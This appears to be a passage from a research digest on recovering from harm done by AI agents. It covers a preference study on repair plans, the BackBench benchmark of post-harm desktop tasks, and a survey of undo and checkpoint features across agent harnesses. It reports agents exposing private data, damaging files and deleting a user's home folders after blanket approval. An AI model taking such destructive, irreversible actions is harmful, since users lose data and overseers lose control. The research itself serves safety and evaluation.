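Stopping comes too late if the agent has already done damage. Li and colleagues define harm recovery as moving from a harmful state to a safe one in a way that matches people's preferences. They asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices, then drew eight criteria from the answers. The criteria are how thorough, focused, quick and likely to succeed a plan is, whether it prevents a recurrence and avoids new harm, how well it communicates the problem, and whether it respects the user's choices.

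A larger group then rated 1,130 pairs of plans. People preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs, even if these were somewhat less thorough and did less to prevent problems in the long term. Communication and user choice mattered more in settings such as mental health support. The raters often disagreed, so no single standard of good repair fits everyone. On the 130 pairs that two people judged, agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

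Li and colleagues built BackBench, a set of 50 desktop tasks that begin after an agent has caused harm, such as exposing private data or damaging files. The agent being tested has either 15 or 50 steps to respond. Human judges watch two agents respond to the same harm and choose the better response, and a statistical model turns these choices into ratings like those in chess.

The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with versions that first wrote ten plans and had another model choose one. When a small model trained on the 1,130 judgements chose the plan, the rating rose by 120 points, which means judges would prefer that version's response about 67% of the time. When a model without this training chose by applying the eight criteria, the rating rose by 75 points, or about 61% of the time. Neither comparison shows how much of the gain came from human preferences and how much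 from choosing among ten plans.

The ratings are also relative, so the better of two responses may still leave much of the harm in place. BackBench assumes someone has already detected the harm, so it doesn't test whether an agent can notice it. The preference for narrow repairs is also risky, because a plan that fixes only the visible symptom can look well targeted. Developers would still need to check the resulting state.

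### Undo in real use

Agents often run inside software that has its own recovery features, such as saved checkpoints, undo commands and approval prompts. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence of how well these features work in 50 systems: 26 coding-agent harnesses, 12 runtimes for long-running agents and 12 research systems. Language models graded the evidence, and Hapuarachchi then checked every label. The study found 128 cases in which someone had used a recovery feature in real work, counting at most one case per feature type in each system.

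| Feature | Reports | Full recovery | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 | 13 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 | 9 |
| Logs of the agent's actions | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| All eight types of feature | 128 | 19 | 45 |

Another 54 reports described partial recovery, and 10 were unclear. Undoing the agent's changes led to full recovery in only one of 15 reports. One user's undo command removed a bad edit along with the user's own unsaved work. Another user chose "allow always" for a stuck installation, and the agent then deleted their home folders. Logs were more useful because people could use them to work out what had happened and repair the damage themselves.

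These figures aren't failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, which people write mainly when something has gone wrong. Successful recoveries probably go unreported. The study is more informative about what the software can do. None of the 38 harnesses and runtimes offered a way to reverse an agent's completed actions in outside systems. They rely on approval prompts and isolated environments to prevent unwanted changes to those systems, and can restore only local files and saved sessions afterwards.
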